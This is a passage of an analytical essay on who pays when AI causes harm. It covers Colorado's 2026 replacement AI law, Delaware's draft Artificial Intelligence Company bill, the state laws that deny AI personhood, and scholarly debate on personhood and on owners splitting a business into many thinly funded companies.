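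The law never took effect. Its start date moved from February to June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from January 2027 and regulates "automated decision-making technology".

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
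|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Technology that uses personal data and computation to materially influence decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, health care, education or public benefits |
| Developer's main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Tell deployers about intended uses, known limits and training data |
| Deployer's main duties | Take reasonable care, run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year | Tell people about the technology, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and offer corrections and human review |
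| Liability | Court presumes that a developer took care if it followed the act's steps | In discrimination lawsuits, each company's share depends on its relative fault |

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the cut in duties to worries about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan committee whose recommendations the legislature adopted. The new name did not cause the cut, and lawmakers could have dropped the impact assessments while keeping the words "artificial intelligence".

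The definition behind the new name affects who is covered, and not always in the companies' favour. The 2024 act covered systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it might not have applied to a lender using a fixed formula written decades ago. The 2026 act requires only computation, so the same formula counts if it materially influences the loan decision. The act excludes ordinary spreadsheets that need human analysis, much as Judge Lin did in the Workday case. It also excludes chatbots if nobody markets them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use.

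Another exclusion covers a "tool" that someone uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A recruiter could have an AI summarise 500 applications without triggering the act, but having it rank them would probably trigger it. Yet a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification can do as much damage as a low ranking.

The rule on fault applies when someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, because only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act. If a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the software's developer 30% at fault and the employer 70%, the developer's share is $30,000. According to Mondaq, the developer would owe nothing if the employer had used the software for something the developer never intended. The act also does not extend joint and several liability beyond existing law, so the applicant may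 not collect the full award if the employer is bankrupt.

Companies often try to shift liability to each other by contract, for instance with a clause that makes the employer cover whatever the developer owes. Colorado's act voids clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory conduct, and Holland & Knight (2026) advises clients to review their AI contracts immediately. This could affect developers more than any change in what the law calls AI. Morrison Foerster reads the act as allowing both developers and deployers to be liable when the technology materially influences a decision. If Colorado's courts agree, a rejected applicant could sue a company like Workday there without having to show, as Derek Mobley did, that it was the employer's agent.

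## Delaware's proposed AI company and the laws that deny AI personhood

Officials in Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, want to let AI systems run companies. In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution telling the state's AI Commission to design a supervised trial of AI agents (BillTrack50, 2025; Delaware News, 2025). In April 2026 Mark Cuban wrote on X that some state should let anyone form a company out of an AI agent and a digital currency, and Meyer replied "On it!" (Spotlight Delaware).

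The resulting draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company "without routine human supervision", and a single owner, called the member, would fund it. This arrangement resembles the hypothetical AI-run company that owed $100,000 and had only $20,000.

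### The company is the person

The legal person in the draft is the company, which is separate from its owner, can hold property, and can sue and be sued in its own name. The AI can do none of this. The draft's definition of "person" includes an AI agent only where the word refers to the company's manager, so that rules about managers make sense when the manager is software.

Supporters sometimes blur the difference between giving legal status to an AI system and giving it to an entity that operates through one. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, their Fortune article supporting the bill, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write of giving "an autonomous system a recognizable legal identity". The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* more accurately describes legal personhood for an entity that operates through an AI agent.

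The difference matters when the AI causes harm. If the owner retrains or replaces the AI, the company remains the same legal person with the same debts. But the owner could also put the software that caused the harm into a new company, which would owe nothing for what it did in the old one. The two authors also say that the company can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the owner can start a lawsuit in the company's name.

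The draft makes the AI a legal agent by calling the manager "an agent of the AIC", a status the *Restatement* would not allow a computer program. It avoids the problem of consent by binding the AI to the company's operating agreement whether or not anyone signs it. The company is the principal, so it is responsible for what its manager does, and the owner normally is not.

The proposal also sets out how courts would determine a program's intent. They would presume that the AI knows any fact it can derive from its training, meant to do whatever it did, and intended the consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. This is one of the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin proposed. If an AIC sold a used machine as new although its own records showed the machine's age, the buyer could sue for fraud without having to prove what was going on inside the software. Without the presumption,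 the claim would probably fail for lack of that proof.

Other provisions are less favourable to people who deal with the company. Everyone counts as knowing what is in its public filings, including its statement of purpose. If an AIC set up to sell garden furniture orders $50,000 of computer chips, it might argue that the supplier should have known the order was unauthorised. A shop that has presented a human as its buyer would find it harder to argue this.

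### When the owner has to pay

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who principally drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial for the liability shield. Under the bill, the owner is not liable for the company's debts merely for owning it. A victim also cannot make the owner pay by arguing that the company was the owner's instrument or legal agent, provided the company was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred.

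To meet that test, an AIC must:

- be able to continue in business and pay its debts as they fall due;
- have enough capital for the kind of business it does;
- own more than the total of its debts, possible debts and a minimum amount;
- hold at least the minimum amount in cash or something close to cash.

Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

Even when the company has enough capital, the owner is liable for using it to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law", and for letting it do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The draft counts a violation as willful if the person should have known that the law prohibited the conduct, which is closer to carelessness than to deliberate wrongdoing.

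Jenkins (2026) reports in *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"* that Ann Lipton, a scholar of business law, doubts the shield would work as intended. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

The draft supports Lipton's doubt in at least two ways. First, the shield covers only the company's liabilities, so the owner can still be liable under other law for its own conduct. The owner chooses the AI, can change its abilities and decides what it may touch. If the owner lets a database assistant erase live data and keeps no backup, the customer can sue the owner for negligence, much as anyone could sue the deployer under the tool rule.

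The other is the owner's duty to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", which the company's creditors can enforce. Suppose the minimum is $20,000, the company holds slightly more than that, and its AI then deletes a customer's records and leaves it owing $100,000. To be adequately capitalized again, the company needs assets of more than $120,000, so the owner has to contribute about $100,000. Read literally, this duty removes the liability shield that the draft grants a few sections earlier.

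A court would have to decide which provision prevails. The owner could point out that the draft protects it from paying the company's debts even "by way of contribution", and argue that the purpose was to limit the owner's liability. The customer could reply that a specific duty, which creditors have a specific right to enforce, should prevail over a general statement. The owner might also dissolve the company quickly, because claimants against a dissolved AIC can recover from its owner only what the owner took out after the dissolution. The drafters could settle most of this by adding one sentence before anyone introduces the bill.

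### A supervised and mostly private trial

For now, an AIC could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which the state relaxes some rules for approved companies and watches what happens. The programme would last 30 months and each test up to 24. A committee would decide who gets in. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, and nobody could appeal its decisions on admission. (The Chief Justice's place is awkward, since disputes with AICs go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, and the state's Supreme Court hears appeals from there.)

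Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, though not from criminal or consumer protection law, and the agency responsible for a rule could refuse. Applicants would have to show that they can shut their AI down. An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" but added that he did not think a company would do this.

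An AIC would have to tell the businesses it deals with that it is a temporary test and that Delaware does not endorse it, and explain how to complain. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, this would stop an AIC from selling to individual consumers. The drafters may not have meant this, because the company must also give counterparties a contact for consumer complaints.

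The disclosures do not help someone who never dealt with the company. A pedestrian hit by an AIC's delivery robot would not have read any notice or agreed to anything. The pedestrian could at least sue in an ordinary court, whereas counterparties must use the Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury.

Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, identifies secrecy as the big question. Documents that participants give the state, including their reports on how a test went, would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. Officials could share them with other regulators, auditors and grand juries, and would have to publish a final report. But a business deciding whether to trust an AIC could not request earlier complaints about it.

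A claimant in a lawsuit could presumably still obtain the company's own logs, which matter more. The AI must document every action it takes, and the owner must keep all of the AI's inputs and outputs. These records are better evidence than Jake Moffatt had about Air Canada's chatbot. However, the owner must keep them for only two years after its test ends, while some claims against a dissolved AIC remain open for three years after it publishes notice of the dissolution. Someone who sued in the third year might find that the owner had lawfully deleted the logs.

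### A target for damages

The best argument for the AIC is that autonomous software already does business and a legal form makes it easier to hold someone responsible. John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that it creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". If the United States offers no such form, they expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

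Both have a stake in the project. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the rules for companies in the trial, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits them. She has said that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already provide about a third of those revenues. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, and if it became insolvent, Delaware would collect any unpaid tax before anyone else was paid, including people the company had harmed.

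A financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the people Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez worry about most, those who run anonymous agents beyond the reach of the courts, are the least likely to give their names to a committee that includes the Attorney General. Those who would apply are identifiable companies, which a victim can already sue. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, has suggested that no clear party is accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong, but in most disputes over AI so far, the airline, the software vendor or the developer has been accountable. For victims in those disputes, an AIC would add a defendant with limited funds and make the existing one harder to hold liable.

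In exchange, the AIC offers logs, minimum capital and an address for legal papers. A victim could well be better off facing an AIC than an ordinary Delaware limited liability company (LLC), which has no minimum capital. An owner willing to let an AI run a business could simply form an LLC instead and have a human sign the papers.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. His press release, carried by Targeted News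 Service, lists the concerns as "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

The bill was still a draft in mid-November, and legislators expect to take it up in 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### States that say AI is not a person

Several other states had ruled out AI personhood before Delaware began drafting its proposal. Under Idaho's 2022 law, AI, "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota changed its general definition of "person" in 2023 to exclude a nearly identical list. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants, weather or astronomical objects.

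These lists suggest that the legislators were thinking mainly about rivers and animals. Activists had been winning legal rights for natural features elsewhere, such as the New Zealand rivers that Harari mentioned at Davos, and AI was easy to add to the lists.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, is about AI alone and goes much further. As introduced, it declares AI systems "nonsentient" and denies them personhood. It bars them from marrying, owning property and serving as a company's officer, director or manager. It also allocates liability, which the three short laws do not:

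| Law or bill | What it does about AI's status | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Denies AI personhood | Not covered |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Leaves AI out of the definition of "person" | Not covered |
| Utah, 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood | Not covered |
| Ohio bill, 2025 | Denies personhood, property, marriage and management roles | The AI's owner or user, and the developer if the AI was defective |

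The laws in the first three rows change very little about liability, because courts there already did not treat AI as a person. Their main effect is to stop future judges or city councils from doing so. Utah's legislators evidently didn't think that denying personhood settled who is liable, because they passed a separate law on generative AI in the same session. Under that law, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection rules cannot defend itself by saying that the AI made the statement or committed the act. This rule is similar to California's AB 316 and does not depend on the law denying personhood.

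The liability clause in Ohio's bill makes the owner or user responsible for harm the AI causes and doesn't mention carelessness, so a court might read it as strict liability. The customer whose records an assistant deleted could then recover from the deployer without proving the deployer was careless. The bill that most firmly classifies AI as only a thing would then give victims something close to the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs.

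None of these laws clearly prevents a Delaware AIC from doing business in those states. Utah's and Idaho's laws deny personhood to AI, but under Delaware's draft the legal person is the company. Ohio's bill does conflict with the draft, because it would void an AI's appointment as a manager. But American courts normally let the state where a company was formed decide who may manage it, so an Ohio judge might still accept the AI manager.

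### What scholars mean by personhood

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum, now a law professor at the University of Virginia, considered whether an AI could be a legal person. One of his examples was an AI trustee that manages money for somebody else. A possible objection is that a trustee must repay losses caused by mismanagement, and an AI has nothing to pay with. Solum replied that it could carry insurance. He thought that whether the law should allow AI trustees was largely a practical question that depended on what the AI could do and what would happen if it failed.

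He treated an AI's claim to constitutional rights as a separate and harder problem. Anyone who believes that an AI might one day be conscious has a reason to protect it, and Ohio's legislators cannot remove that reason by declaring AI nonsentient. But that reason concerns what people owe the AI and doesn't help decide who pays a customer for lost data, and a company can be a legal person without anyone supposing that it has feelings.

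Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant wrote the best-known case against AI personhood in 2017, the year the European Parliament proposed a legal status of "electronic persons". In *Of, for, and by the people*, they accept that lawmakers could make an AI a legal person, since legal personality is a set of rights and duties that can be granted separately. They object because people would use the AI's legal status to escape liability, leaving victims with a defendant that can neither pay nor be punished.

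One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that propped up the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that its members did not have to pay its debts because the council was a legal person separate from them.

Joel Leibo and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, also treat personhood as a bundle but are more favorable to AI personhood. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), they argue that societies can assign the parts separately to solve particular problems, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious or rational. For example, a society could make an AI subject to sanctions for breaking a contract, so that the other party has something to enforce the contract against.

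For centuries, shipping law has let the owner of a damaged pier have a court seize and sell the ship that hit it, even if the ship's owner is on the other side of the world. This works even though a ship has no intentions, because the ship is worth money. The example favours Leibo's approach when the AI controls something valuable, and Bryson's when it doesn't.

The two papers' positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both treat personhood as something lawmakers can grant in parts. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant fear that AI will get protection for its owners without a duty to compensate the people it harms. Delaware's drafters at least tried to include both, and whether they succeeded depends on how much capital the company must hold.

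### Ten companies instead of one

Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an economist's version of this worry, from Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. He points out that AI companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them.

Suppose an owner has $200,000 to invest in a service that tidies customers' databases, and one of its assistants deletes $100,000 worth of records. What the customer gets depends on how the owner arranged the same money:

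| The owner's arrangement | Funds of the company that caused the loss | Customer receives | Customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Five companies with $40,000 each | $40,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Ten companies with $20,000 each | $20,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

In the last row, each company could meet a $20,000 minimum, and the other nine would keep $180,000 that the customer cannot claim. The owner also has less reason to be careful, because a deletion now costs it $20,000 instead of $100,000. Making owners combine their companies into pairs would not help much, since the customer would still lose $60,000.

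People were dividing businesses into separate companies to limit liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a taxi injured a pedestrian. The fleet's owner had allegedly divided it among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The court refused to hold him personally liable on those facts alone, and said that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. AI makes this arrangement cheaper, because each new company may need only a registration rather than drivers and cabs.

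Delaware's draft has some protection against this. An AIC cannot own another AIC, and an owner needs separate approval for each new use it tests, so the committee could notice an applicant splitting up a business. But the draft does not limit how many AICs one owner may have. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC from the trial into ordinary law if the test goes well, and the committee's scrutiny might end then.

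Zucca's second problem is that many of these companies would run on the same model. Suppose 10,000 AICs each have a one in a hundred chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. If the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, which it can cover by charging each company about $1,000 plus overhead. If one defect in the shared model makes them all fail together, the insurer owes nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in a hundred. The average yearly loss is the same, but hardly any insurer that had charged $1,000 per company could pay $1 billion.

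Combining an owner's companies doesn't solve this either. If the same defect hit all ten database companies at once, they would have $200,000 in total to cover $1 million in harm, leaving customers $800,000 short. Zucca concludes that the model's developer should bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay, since it is the one that could have fixed the defect. For comparison, he cites the rule that a bank that packages loans and sells them to investors must keep at least 5% of the risk. A developer that kept 5% of this shortfall would pay $40,000.

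Capital rules can also exclude the worst cases by design. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If experts expected a shared failure once in 500 years, it would fall outside that standard, and spending money to prevent it would not reduce the capital a company must hold. Delaware's requirement of "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged" is vague and could be read to include or exclude such failures.

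### Who bears the loss

To see what the name adds, go back to a single business with $20,000 whose AI causes a $100,000 loss, and suppose that its owner did nothing careless. What the customer receives depends on the rule and on whether the owner has money:

| Rule | Customer receives if the owner is rich | Customer receives if the owner is an empty shell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC that uses AI as a tool | $20,000 | $20,000 |
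| AIC, if courts put the shield first | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| AIC, if creditors can enforce the duty to top up | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| AIC that must hold $100,000 in cash | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Ohio's bill, with an ordinary LLC as the AI's owner or user | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The AI has a different kind of status in each of the first, second and last rows, but the customer receives the same amount. Ohio's bill makes the owner or user of the AI responsible, but that can be an LLC with $20,000 in the bank, and denying the AI personhood doesn't give the LLC more money to pay the customer. The customer receives more in two of the AIC rows than in the third. All three have the same AI manager and the same legal person, but they differ in who has to supply the money.

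The second column is the main concern, because an owner who wanted to avoid paying would choose to be a shell company with no assets. Delaware's committee would ask for proof that an applicant is adequately capitalized, but the draft's continuing capital test applies to the AIC, not its owner. To make the top-up duty useful to victims, the drafters would have to test the owner's finances throughout the trial or require coverage from an insurer that can pay.
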